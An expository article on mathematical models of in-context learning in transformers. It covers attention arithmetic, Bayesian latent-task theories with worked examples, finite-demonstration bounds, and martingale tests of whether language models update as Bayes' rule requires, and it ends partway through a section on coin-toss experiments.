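# Mathematical models of in-context learning in transformers

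## In-context learning, and what a mathematical model of it can show

In-context learning is a trained language model's ability to do a task better by using material in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusted). The material may be a few worked examples, a description of the task, or both. A mathematical model of in-context learning is an attempt to describe the computation that turns this material into a better answer.

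A short prompt with made-up labels shows the ability in a bare form:

```
The train was late and the seats were filthy -> bar
Our guide was patient and very funny -> foo
The room smelled of damp all week -> bar
We laughed the whole way home -> foo
I would happily stay there again ->
```

A capable model continues with "foo". Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave prompts of this kind to open models of three to four billion parameters. With one example per label the right label came out about 20% of the time, with two per label 60–80%, and with six 96%. (A model can output any token in its vocabulary, so blind guessing would score far below 50%.)

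Ordinary text does not associate "foo" with a pleasant holiday. If the labels "foo" and "bar" are swapped in every line of the prompt, the right answer becomes "bar", so the model must get the pairing from the prompt rather than from its weights. The weights do not change while the model processes the prompt, and it was trained only to predict the next piece of text. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) used "foo" and "bar" so that models could not rely on the meanings of the label words. Replacing meaningful labels with these reduced accuracy only a little in large models but considerably in small ones.

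In-context learning became widely known with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on more than two dozen datasets without updating its weights. On the quiz dataset TriviaQA, it scored 64.3% with only a description of the task, 68.0% with one example added and 71.2% with many. They deliberately left open whether the model was learning new tasks from its prompt or recognising tasks from its training, and much of the later theory is an argument over this question.

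Some terms will recur. A *demonstration* is one worked input-output example in the prompt, such as any of the first four lines above. The *query* is the new input at the end, which the model must answer. An *instruction* describes in words what the model is to do ("write foo if the author enjoyed it"). *Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. In notation close to that of Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a survey of the field, the demonstrations are a set $D = \{(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)\}$, the query is $x$, and the model's answer is

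$$\hat{y} = F_\theta(D, x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Ordinary machine learning would use $D$ to change $\theta$. Here $\theta$ stays put and $D$ is simply part of the input.

### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one. From then on every position in the prompt has a running vector, the *residual stream*, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel, because the parts of the network affect one another only through what they add to it and read from it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this to the vector $h_i$ at position $i$:

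$$h_i' = h_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{head}(h_1,\dots,h_i), \qquad h_i^{\text{new}} = h_i' + \text{MLP}(h_i').$$

The attention heads come first. A head copies information from earlier positions to the current one, and it uses four weight matrices to do so. Three of them produce a query vector, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q h_i, \qquad k_j = W_K h_j, \qquad v_j = W_V h_j.$$

(The query vector exists at every position and has nothing to do with the query at the end of the prompt. The clash of names is unfortunate, but everybody uses both.) The dot product of a query vector with a key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

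$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{head output} = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j,$$

with $d$ the number of coordinates in a key. The sums stop at $i$ because a position has no access to what comes after it.

Suppose the final arrow of the prompt can attend to only three positions, a "foo", a "bar" and itself, with scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the attention weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the value is +1 at "foo", −1 at "bar" and 0 at the arrow, the weighted sum is 0.665 − 0.245 = 0.420, a push towards "foo". Raising the first score from 2 to 4 increases its weight to 0.936. Adding the same number to all three scores does not change the weights. The weights always sum to 1, even when there is nothing useful for the head to copy. Many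 proofs avoid the exponential by using *linear attention*, which takes the scores themselves as weights. In this example, the weighted sum would then be 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + 0 = 1.

Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head does two separable jobs. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions the head copies from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies and in what form. When layers are stacked, a head in a later layer can match on information that an earlier head copied. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, depend on this.

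The *MLP* follows attention in each layer. It multiplies the vector at each position by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It processes each position separately, so information from a demonstration can reach the query only through attention.

After the last layer (GPT-3 has 96), the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a number called a *logit* for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into next-token probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

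The *log-likelihood* of a text is the natural logarithm of that product, and its unit is the *nat*. A model that gives "foo" a probability of 0.8 and "bar" 0.1 assigns "foo" a log-likelihood of ln 0.8 = −0.22 nats, and "foo" leads "bar" by ln 8 = 2.08 nats. Pretraining adjusts the weights to make the loss, which is the average negative log-likelihood per token, as small as possible. The *KL divergence*

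$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

is the average number of extra nats of loss from predicting with probabilities $q$ when the text really follows $p$. It is zero only when the two agree. If "foo" is right nine times in ten and a model puts even odds on "foo" and "bar", the cost is 0.37 nats per answer.

A transformer's weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, but its answer can still depend on the demonstrations because the final position computes it from their keys and values, which change with the prompt. It is harder to explain which function of the prompt the weights compute, and why training on next-token prediction should have produced that function.

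The answer matters to interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internals. The same weights can label sentences under one prompt and translate them under another, without retraining. Researchers who inspect the weights therefore need to know how the network responds to prompts before they can say what it will do. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda by Usman Anwar and colleagues, lists in-context learning first among its open scientific problems for this reason. It warns that material in a prompt might bring out dangerous abilities or get round safeguards in ways nobody can predict without knowing the mechanism.

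The agenda divides existing theories into two groups. In the first, the model matches the prompt to patterns it learned in pretraining. In the second, the model acquires a learning algorithm in pretraining and runs it during the forward pass. According to the agenda, theories in the first group are incomplete because they cover only demonstrations, while models also learn tasks from feedback given during a conversation. Two years later, the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) still described the mechanism as an open question.

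### Six kinds of claim

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, labels its statements as theorems, proof sketches, empirical laws or open programmes, because the same phenomenon can often be idealised in several incompatible ways. Claims about in-context learning need slightly different categories. Gradient descent, for example, means changing a rule's parameters in small steps that each reduce its error, but researchers who say "the transformer learns from its prompt by gradient descent" could mean at least six things.

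They could mean that a transformer is *able* to do this. This is proved by construction, which means writing down weights and checking that they carry out the procedure. The 2024 agenda cites a theorem that a transformer with 2*L* layers can simulate *L* steps of gradient descent on a small two-layer network. Gao and Gao likewise set the weights of a three-layer transformer by hand so that it labels a query by looking up demonstrations of the same class. A construction does not show that any trained model has such weights, and this objection remains relevant. According to Zhou and colleagues, Shen and others found that the hand-built weights in this literature have properties that do not match those of real models.

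A stronger claim is that the procedure *minimises the training loss*. Elhage and colleagues give the simplest case, a transformer with no layers at all, which can predict the next token only from the current one. Let $p$ be the true probabilities of what follows some token and $q$ the model's. The average loss after that token is then

$$-\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y) + \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

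The first term on the right does not depend on the model, and the second vanishes when $q = p$. So the best such model reproduces the frequencies of adjacent pairs in its training text. For example, if "Obama" follows "Barack" nine times in ten, the model gives "Obama" a probability of 0.9. This kind of argument is attractive because it does not require knowing the weights, but it does not show that training reaches the minimum or that a network of limited size can represent it.

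Whether *training finds the procedure* usually has to be tested by experiment. Gao and Gao trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial labelling task and looked for the parts of their hand-built one. The lookup appeared in every run. The hand-built version also had a gate, which suppresses copying when no label in the prompt has occurred twice. Six runs on two kinds of training data produced no gate. It appeared only with a third kind of data, in which copying an unrepeated label did not help, and then in all four of the runs that learned the task. So a hand-built transformer can contain parts that training does not produce unless they help on the training data. The trained network had only 3.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of 48 artificial words, so these results may not hold for a model pretrained on ordinary text.

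The fourth kind of claim is an *algebraic identity*. For linear attention with query vector $q$,

$$\sum_j v_j\,(k_j \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}\Big)\, q,$$

so the demonstrations act on $q$ as an extra weight matrix would. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of products of two vectors, and Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, built on this likeness to describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. The identity is correct, but it holds for every choice of weights, random ones included, and so it cannot show that the extra matrix makes the answers any better. Dai and colleagues therefore added experiments comparing prompts with real fine-tuning, and Zhou and colleagues report that later researchers disputed the metrics and baselines.

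A result that is guaranteed by an experiment's design is easy to mistake for a finding. Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, then transplanted the keys and values at the label tokens from the swapped prompt into a run on the original, at every layer. In one model this reproduced the whole effect of the swap, 7.18 nats. A reviewer pointed out to them that this must happen in any transformer, trained or not, because the two prompts differ only at those tokens. The result is therefore not evidence that label tokens store the task.

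Another claim is that *a formula fits the model's behaviour*. Suppose a model is given the demonstrations 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and the query 3, and answers 6. Least squares (the line with the smallest squared error), gradient descent run to convergence and a stored rule for doubling all predict 6, so agreement on such prompts cannot tell them apart. The natural test is to use prompts unlike the ones in training. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites an experiment in which transformers trained to do least-squares regression in context failed once the distribution of prompts shifted, which a model really computing least squares would not do. A formula can also fail on prompts closer to those it was fitted to. Gao and Gao fitted a formula for how much attention certain heads pay to matching labels, using prompts with twelve demonstrations. In one of their models, it predicted this attention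 with a median error of 0.07 on prompts with a single demonstration per label, but the error was 0.15 at eighteen demonstrations, about double the limit they had set beforehand.

The last kind of claim rests on *intervention*, in which an experimenter changes one component, holds the rest of the setup fixed and measures how the answer changes. Gao and Gao picked twenty heads that seemed to read off the matching labels and replaced each head's output with its average over many prompts. On new prompts, the lead of the right label over the wrong one fell by 0.74 nats. Doing the same to twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by only 0.02 nats. Intervention gives the most direct evidence that a component causes the behaviour, but only for the prompts and models tested, and it doesn't show what rule the component computes. A weak result is also hard to interpret. Replacing any one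 of the twenty chosen heads alone reduced the lead by at most 0.09 nats, so an experimenter who tested them one at a time could easily have concluded that they hardly mattered.

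## Demonstrations as evidence about a hidden task

A language model can reduce its loss by inferring from the earlier text what kind of document it is predicting. For example, "Marie Curie was" continues differently in a list of nationalities than in an account of her childhood. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued that this ability, learned from ordinary documents, is enough to produce in-context learning. On their account, demonstrations are evidence about a hidden task, and the model's answer follows from that evidence by Bayes' rule. Zhou and colleagues credit them with the first Bayesian account of in-context learning.

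Xie and colleagues assume that pretraining has minimised the training loss, so the model's next-token probabilities equal the true ones for its training text. This lets them set the transformer aside and ask only what would probably come next if a prompt appeared in the pretraining text.

### Text from a hidden Markov model

Their running example is a prompt that pairs names with nationalities:

```
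Albert Einstein was German
Mahatma Gandhi was Indian
Marie Curie was
```

GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

To model the text behind such prompts, they use a *hidden Markov model*, which generates text from a chain of hidden states. Each state depends only on the one before it, through a table of transition probabilities, and emits a token. A reader sees only the tokens. In the example, a hidden state can be a person paired with a property. The state (Einstein, name) emits "Albert Einstein", and (Einstein, nationality) emits "German". In an encyclopedia biography, the property tends to move from name to nationality and then to occupation, while the person stays the same for some time.

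The *latent task* (Xie and colleagues call it a concept) is the table of transitions. One table has transitions from names to nationalities, and another might have transitions from names to birthplaces. For every pretraining document, the generator draws one latent task $\tau$ from a prior distribution $p(\tau)$ and keeps it for the whole document. The document doesn't name the task, so a model can predict the next property well only by inferring the table from the tokens so far.

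A prompt is an unusual document under this model. Each demonstration follows the biography table, but the prompt then jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", where a biography would continue with Einstein's occupation. Such jumps are improbable even under the right task. The standard convergence theorem for Bayesian inference does not apply here because it typically assumes independent observations from the model's own distribution. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that the inference can still work despite the jumps.

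### Why the wrong tasks drop out

Let $D_n$ be a set of $n$ demonstrations, $x$ the query and $\tau^*$ the task that produced the prompt. The probability of an answer $y$ is an average over all tasks, weighted by the posterior, which is the probability of each task given the prompt:

$$p(y \mid D_n, x) = \int p(y \mid D_n, x, \tau)\; p(\tau \mid D_n, x)\, d\tau.$$

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to $p(D_n, x \mid \tau)\,p(\tau)$, the likelihood of the prompt under a task times the prior probability of that task. Only relative sizes matter, so we can divide every likelihood by the likelihood under the right task. Define the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration as

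$$r_n(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{p(D_n, x \mid \tau)}{p(D_n, x \mid \tau^*)}.$$

The average over tasks then becomes

$$p(y \mid D_n, x) \;\propto\; \int p(y \mid D_n, x, \tau)\; e^{\,n\, r_n(\tau)}\; p(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

For the right task, $r_n$ is zero, so the exponential factor is 1 however long the prompt gets. Suppose $r_n$ settles at −0.5 for some wrong task. Its factor is then $e^{-5} = 0.0067$ after ten demonstrations and $e^{-10} = 0.000045$ after twenty. If $r_n$ settles at a negative number for every wrong task, their contributions to the integral shrink to zero as the prompt grows, and only the right task's prediction is left.

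It remains to show that $r_n$ does settle at a negative number. This would be easy if the demonstrations were independent draws from the right task. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio would be a sum with one term per demonstration, and its average would tend to minus the KL divergence between the right task and the wrong one, which is negative whenever the two differ. In a hidden Markov model the demonstrations are not independent, because the state after a line break depends on the state before it. Xie and colleagues therefore assume that a special set of hidden states emits the delimiter (here the line break), and that no other state can. A line break then reveals that the chain is somewhere in this set. They also put bounds on how likely the chain is to enter it. With these assumptions, the likelihood of the prompt splits into a product over demonstrations, up to a constant factor for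 each, and the limit satisfies

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} r_n(\tau) \;<\; -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{KL}_j(\tau^* \| \tau) \;+\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens in a demonstration, and $\text{KL}_j$ is the average evidence for the right task from token $j$, given the tokens before it. The term $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ allows for demonstrations that begin where a document seldom would, and $\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$ for the unnatural line breaks. The right-hand side is negative when

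$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{KL}_j(\tau^* \| \tau) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

This is the *distinguishability condition*: each demonstration must carry more evidence than its unnatural start and delimiter can cost. The main theorem is that if the condition holds for every wrong task, then with enough demonstrations the model's top answer is also the right task's top answer, and no other predictor has a lower error rate. (The prompt must also start its demonstrations roughly the way text continues after a line break in training. Otherwise the model could have the right task and still misread where in the chain the query begins.)

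The sum runs over every token of a demonstration, so the input's words count as evidence along with the label. The error terms do not grow with $k$, so longer demonstrations make the condition easier to meet. Some tasks are too alike to satisfy it, but they also predict similar answers. Two further theorems show that the extra error in these cases falls roughly as $1/k$.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the error terms are worst-case bounds. For instance, $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ is $\ln(1/c)$, where $c$ is a lower bound on the probability of every starting state. With 100 hidden states, $c$ cannot exceed 0.01, so the term is at least 4.6 nats, which is a lot of evidence for a short demonstration to provide.

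### A numerical example

Suppose the prior odds of the right task are 1 to 99, and each demonstration is 4 times as likely under the right task as under the alternatives. The odds after $n$ demonstrations are $4^n$ to 99. After three demonstrations they are 64 to 99, a posterior probability of 39%. A fourth demonstration raises the posterior to 72%, and a fifth to 91%.

Each demonstration contributes ln 4 = 1.39 nats of evidence, so four are enough to overcome the prior deficit of ln 99 = 4.60 nats. If the mismatch between prompts and ordinary text can reduce the evidence by up to 1 nat per demonstration, each one is guaranteed to contribute only 0.39 nats, and it takes twelve to guarantee at least even odds.

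| Demonstrations | Posterior, no mismatch | Lowest possible posterior, mismatch up to 1 nat each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 39% | 3% |
| 4 | 72% | 5% |
| 5 | 91% | 7% |
| 12 | over 99.99% | 51% |

If the mismatch could reduce the evidence from each demonstration by 1.5 nats, no number of demonstrations would be enough for the guarantee. If each demonstration were made long enough to provide twice the evidence, 2.77 nats, and the loss stayed at 1 nat, the number needed for the guarantee would fall from twelve to three.

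The answer changes more gradually than the top-ranked task does, because the model averages over tasks. Suppose the right task gives "Polish" a probability of 0.9 and the alternatives give it 0.05. The model should then give "Polish" a probability of 0.39 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 0.05 = 0.38 after three demonstrations and 0.83 after five.

### Experiments on synthetic documents

Nobody can list the latent tasks in real pretraining text, so Xie and colleagues built GINC, a small artificial corpus whose latent tasks were all known. It has five latent tasks, each a random table of transitions between ten properties. It also has ten entities, which correspond to the people in the example, and a fixed table gives the token for each pair of entity and property. The entity stays the same from one step to the next at least 90% of the time. They generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in total, in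 versions with vocabularies of 50, 100 and 150 tokens. The test prompts had up to 64 demonstrations, each three to ten tokens long.

They trained transformers in the style of GPT-2, and also LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Both learned in context, and accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations and with their length, as the theory predicts. These are the results with ten-token demonstrations, 64 to a prompt, and the smallest vocabulary:

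| Model | Parameters | Validation loss | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% |

A larger vocabulary made the problem easier. The 4-layer transformer reached 92.8% accuracy with a vocabulary of 150 tokens. A model has to infer the current hidden state as well as the task, and with a larger vocabulary, fewer states share a token, so the state is easier to infer.

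Three ablations test whether the latent tasks matter. When all the training documents came from a single task, extra demonstrations did not help. In-context learning also failed after training on random transitions, although that data contained every possible pair of adjacent tokens. And it failed when the prompts came from five tasks that were not in the training mixture. So in this setting, in-context learning requires a variety of training tasks and does not extend to tasks outside the mixture.

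The theory assumes a perfectly fitted model, so it cannot explain other results in which models with similar losses differ in accuracy. The 16-layer transformer beat the 12-layer one at the same validation loss, which Xie and colleagues take as a sign that size helps in-context learning beyond lowering the loss. The evidence for this is thin, because the 95% intervals of the two overlap and the smaller model was marginally ahead with the largest vocabulary (98.4% to 98.1%). The LSTM is stronger evidence that in-context learning depends on more than loss. Its loss was slightly worse than that of the two larger transformers, but its accuracy was more than ten points higher. Prompts are rare sequences relative to the training text, so two models can have almost the same average loss and still perform very differently on prompts.

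Accuracy also depended on the order of the demonstrations. The experiment tested all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four demonstrations, and accuracy varied by 10–40 percentage points within a set. In the theory, order is irrelevant in the limit of infinitely many demonstrations. With only four, the jumps between demonstrations could make some orders more misleading than others even for a perfect predictor. The experiment does not separate this effect from errors in the trained model.

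In a variant of GINC with twelve tasks and more predictable transitions, accuracy was higher with no demonstrations than with a few, but it recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unnatural format initially interferes with the model's predictions. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the first few demonstrations provide little certain evidence and each adds a penalty.

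They also tested the prediction that longer demonstrations improve accuracy on GPT-3, using LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Five demonstrations of 200–300 characters gave 69.8% accuracy, and five of 500–600 characters gave 70.7%, even though the test passages were short. Repeating the five short demonstrations to match the total length of the long ones gave 69.6%. The differences match the prediction but are about one percentage point.

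### A finite number of demonstrations

The theorem holds only in the limit of infinitely many demonstrations, while users typically supply a handful. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved a version for a finite number of demonstrations. Their version does not assume a hidden Markov model. The pretraining text can be any mixture of tasks, provided that within a task the text after a line break is nearly independent of the text before it, every token always has at least some minimum probability, and no task is too rare. The trained model also does not have to match the true probabilities exactly, but only come close to them.

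Let $c_1$ measure the independence (1 if it is exact), let $c_2$ be the minimum token probability, and let KL be the average evidence in one demonstration of $T$ tokens. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a wrong task then satisfies

$$\frac{p(D_n \mid \tau)}{p(D_n \mid \tau^*)} < \exp\!\left(-\frac{n}{2}\Big(\text{KL} - 8\ln\frac{1}{c_1 c_2}\Big)\right) \quad\text{once}\quad n > \frac{16\,T^2 \ln^2(1/c_2)\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\text{KL}^2}.$$

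This has the same form as before, with evidence minus a mismatch penalty in the exponent, but the penalty is large. If no token is ever less likely than one in a thousand, each demonstration needs more than 8 × ln 1000 ≈ 55 nats of evidence. For 20-token demonstrations with 60 nats each, the formula gives 255 as the number needed to be 95% sure that a wrong task's likelihood is under 1% of the right one's, although one such demonstration would normally be plenty. A demonstration of $T$ tokens can hold at most $T\ln(1/c_2)$ nats, so the guarantee never applies to demonstrations of eight tokens or fewer, such as "Albert Einstein was German" if each word is a token. Wies and colleagues established that the required number of demonstrations is finite and grows only polynomially as the requirements tighten, but their formula is no guide to how many a user should write.

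Their result still holds if the labels in the demonstrations are randomly flipped. The minimum token probability limits how much evidence a wrong label can remove, and the inputs can supply enough evidence to make up for the loss. They conclude that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying a task than learning one.

### An imperfect fit and other kinds of text

Later work measures the effect of an imperfect fit more directly. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study prompts whose answers are numbers and measure squared error. For a given prompt, let $m$ be the average of the true answer over the posterior and $v$ its variance. A model that answers $M$ has expected error

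$$(M - m)^2 + v.$$

The first term, averaged over prompts, is the *Bayes gap*, which more pretraining can shrink. The second does not depend on the model, and only more demonstrations can reduce it. In the numerical example, if the right task predicts 1 and the others predict 0, the best answer after three demonstrations is 0.39, and its expected error is 0.39 × 0.61 = 0.24. A model that answers 0.5 adds a Bayes gap of 0.01.

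Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the part of the error due to confusing one family of tasks with another falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations. The remaining error comes from the difficulty of learning within the right family. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions whose exact Bayesian answer they could compute. (For linear functions alone, with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, that answer is ridge regression.) The transformer followed it closely, and after a few demonstrations it came close to a predictor that was given the family in advance. However, their bound on the Bayes gap covers only a simplified transformer that gives every demonstration equal attention. They also trained their model on prompts of the same kind as the test prompts, so it faced none of the unnatural jumps that were the main difficulty for Xie and colleagues.

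Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, do not assume hidden-Markov text or any particular architecture. Any network that minimises next-token loss must match the true uncertainty at every position. In text whose statistics do not change with position, that uncertainty cannot rise as the context grows, and it falls whenever the context helps to identify the source. They test this on a bag of biased coins, where each training sequence consists of tosses of one coin and the network has to infer which.

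With three equally common coins that land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, the loss on the fair coin starts at 0.693 nats. It rises to 0.707 after one toss, because a single head makes the 75% coin seem more likely, and falls only later. Transformers showed this initial rise in experiments. The loss on one task therefore depends on which other tasks were in the training data.

The exponential rates also depend on how many coins there are and how much their biases differ. With a few distinct coins, the excess loss eventually falls exponentially, as $e^{n r_n}$ suggests. With very many coins of nearly equal bias, the average excess after $\ell$ tosses is about $1/(2\ell)$ nats, so halving it takes twice as much context. Real tasks surely blend into one another too, and fast identification of a single task may be a feature of models with a short list of tasks. The result of Riechers and colleagues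 covers only sequences like those in training, so it doesn't extend to the unnatural format of prompts.

### Tasks outside the pretraining family

The hardest assumption to give up is that the pretraining mixture already contains the right task. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a task with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the demonstrations are. Consistent with this, models trained on GINC failed on new tasks. But language models can learn to label pleasant holidays "foo", a code that training documents are unlikely to have used. Wies and colleagues leave such cases open.

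One reply is that the latent task is broader, such as "text that assigns arbitrary codes consistently", and the training data has plenty of such text. This may well be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any success could count as recognition of some sufficiently broad task. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the latent variable in a language model is implicit. Researchers neither know nor control it. GINC avoids this problem only because its makers fixed the tasks beforehand.

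Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, offer another way out. A model cannot select a task with zero prior probability as a whole, but it may be able to carry it out as a series of familiar subtasks, with the errors of the steps adding up. They take the division into steps as given and do not explain how a model would find it. For familiar tasks, they bound the difference between the model's probability for an answer and the right task's by

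$$\beta e^{-\alpha n} + \varepsilon_M,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants and $\varepsilon_M$ is the model's own departure from the Bayesian prediction. Extra demonstrations shrink only the first term.

### The missing mechanism

None of this explains how a transformer computes a posterior. Xie and colleagues derive what a perfect predictor would answer, and their account applies equally to an LSTM and a transformer. Zhao calls the inference *amortized* because the heavy computation happens once, during pretraining. The forward pass then approximates the result of Bayes' rule without storing an explicit prior or carrying out the calculation. Results on GINC do not settle the question either, because they show whether the top answer is right, not whether the probabilities change as Bayes' rule requires.

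Some later papers specify how a transformer could use its context as evidence about a hidden task. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning*, combine latent tasks with a one-layer transformer that has no residual connections or normalisation. They show that suitable demonstrations shift its output towards the distribution of the query's task, and they relate this shift to context length and the KL divergence between the pretraining and query tasks. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) uses sequences in which each token depends on one of several earlier positions, chosen at random with hidden weights that differ from sequence to sequence. The paper proposes that the transformer estimates these weights by mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent suited to quantities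 that must stay positive and sum to 1.

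## Whether language models update their predictions as Bayes' rule requires

Checking a model against Bayes' rule normally requires knowing its prior, and nobody knows the prior of a model pretrained on ordinary text. The check is possible without the prior if the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin. By de Finetti's theorem, a predictor that gives every order of the tosses the same probability is equivalent to a Bayesian with some prior over the coin's bias. The converse also holds, so a predictor that gives different orders different probabilities is not Bayesian about such data under any prior.

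### What Bayes' rule requires of a coin

Suppose every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ on the next toss. For 3 heads in 4 tosses this is 4/6. The next toss will move the prediction to 5/7 if it is heads and to 4/7 if it is tails, and the average of these, weighted by how likely each is, comes to

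$$\frac46\cdot\frac57+\frac26\cdot\frac47=\frac{28}{42}=\frac46.$$

Under Bayes' rule, the expected future prediction equals the present one, because any expected change should already be included in the present prediction. This *martingale property* holds for every prior and any number of tosses ahead.

To test whether a language model updates its predictions as Bayes' rule requires, researchers put some coin tosses in the prompt and let the model generate more, one at a time, from its own predictions. The generated tosses contain no new information about the coin, so the average prediction over many repetitions should not change.

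Bayes' rule also determines how fast uncertainty shrinks. The posterior for the coin's bias has a standard deviation of 0.18 after 3 heads in 4 tosses and 0.04 after 75 heads in 100. With plenty of data, the prior hardly matters, and quadrupling the number of tosses halves the standard deviation.

### The martingale test on language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran these tests on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some cases, GPT-4. In their example, a company has drug trial results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model lacks the martingale property, its forecast for a patient can depend on whether the company fills in that patient's result first or last.

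One test compared the average outcome early and late in the generated data. Another checked whether later changes were correlated with earlier outcomes, which they should not be if the model follows Bayes' rule. A model failed a test if its result fell outside the 95% range for a true Bayesian predictor sampled in the same way.

| Data | In the prompt | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses of a coin with 30%, 50% or 70% heads | 50 | 25 | Most models pass; GPT-4 fails at 30% and 50% |
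| The same | 50 | 100 | Failures are more frequent |
| Numbers from a normal distribution with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | All but GPT-3.5 clearly fail |
| Patients described in words, with a symptom that raises the chance of a disease from 30% to 70% | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fail |

One study measured a language model's uncertainty about a coin's bias by estimating the bias from each sequence of tosses the model generated and looking at how much the estimates varied. As the prompt got longer, this variation shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule requires in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when the prompt contained few tosses. The larger GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

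Falck and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian is false. As a claim about exact Bayesian inference this seems right to draw from their data. It is harder to say how bad the approximation is, because rare slips add up when a model generates its own data. If each generated toss had a 1% chance of derailing the sequence, 22% of sequences would go wrong within 25 tosses and 63% within 100. They kept the sequences short and removed outliers for this reason. Slips might still explain some of the failures at 100 tosses, but GPT-4's failures at 25 are harder to excuse. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coins than the larger GPT-3, possibly because of instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests.)

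The failure matters to anyone who uses a model to simulate a sample. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) points out that social scientists usually treat survey responses as exchangeable, but simulated responses may not be.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions and a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. They had it answer the same question repeatedly, with all its earlier answers in context. The average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Placing five independently sampled answers in the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift. The researchers suggest that, for questions like these, the violation of the martingale property is largely temporary. However, they note that a stable average is a weaker condition than the martingale property. A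 model that merely copied the frequencies of earlier answers would also settle. Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024, as do most of the newer language models in the studies below, so the figures may not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Coin tosses and short memories

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They read the probabilities of heads and tails directly from open models. Before any tosses, every model favoured heads, and models without instruction tuning typically gave it a probability of 60–80%. Those models largely ignored a sentence in the prompt stating how often the coin landed heads, but actual tosses had much more effect. Just three tosses considerably improved Llama-3.1-8B's predictions, although even 100 did not bring them all the way to the right probability.

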